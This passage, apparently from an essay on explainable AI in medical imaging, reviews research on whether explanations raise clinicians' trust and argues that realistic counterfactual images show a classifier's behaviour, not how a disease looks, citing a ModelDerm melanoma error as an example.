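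Other research on doctors has mostly measured trust alone. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (2024), a systematic review of explanations of any kind, covers seven studies of medical imaging. Four found that explanations were associated with higher trust, two found little or no effect, and one was unclear. In one survey of pathologists, 70% agreed that explanations had increased their trust, which would be a bad result if the classifier was often wrong.

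The ratings of CEM-MAF, described earlier, have the same limitation. A better study would ask participants to predict the classifier's labels for new images, including some that it gets wrong, and record their confidence. If confidence rises but the predictions don't improve, the explanations have made people overconfident. One group should see only example images, as in the study by Sixt and colleagues.

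### Mistaking the classifier for the disease

A realistic medical counterfactual looks like a picture of what a disease would do to a patient. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging* (2025) presents its images this way, as showing how an eye would have looked with diabetic retinopathy, and suggests using them to train clinicians and educate patients. Experts couldn't distinguish its generated photographs of the retina from real ones, but they could identify its generated cross-sectional scans more often than chance.

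Such realism doesn't show that the disease would affect this particular eye as pictured. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* gives an example made for auditing instead, from a brain scan with a real tumour that the classifier missed. The counterfactual shows a small change that would switch the classifier's output to "tumour", which helps explain why it failed but doesn't show what tumours look like.

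In a more worrying example from the skin audit, ModelDerm labelled a real melanoma as benign. In the counterfactual that it labelled malignant, the lesion was lighter and redder, and the surrounding skin had less hair. Dermatologists don't normally regard darker pigment as a sign that a lesion is harmless, so a medical student who took this image as a lesson about melanoma would learn something dangerous. The same image would be a useful warning about the classifier if it were shown with the confirmed diagnosis and a caption stating that it illustrates ModelDerm's error.
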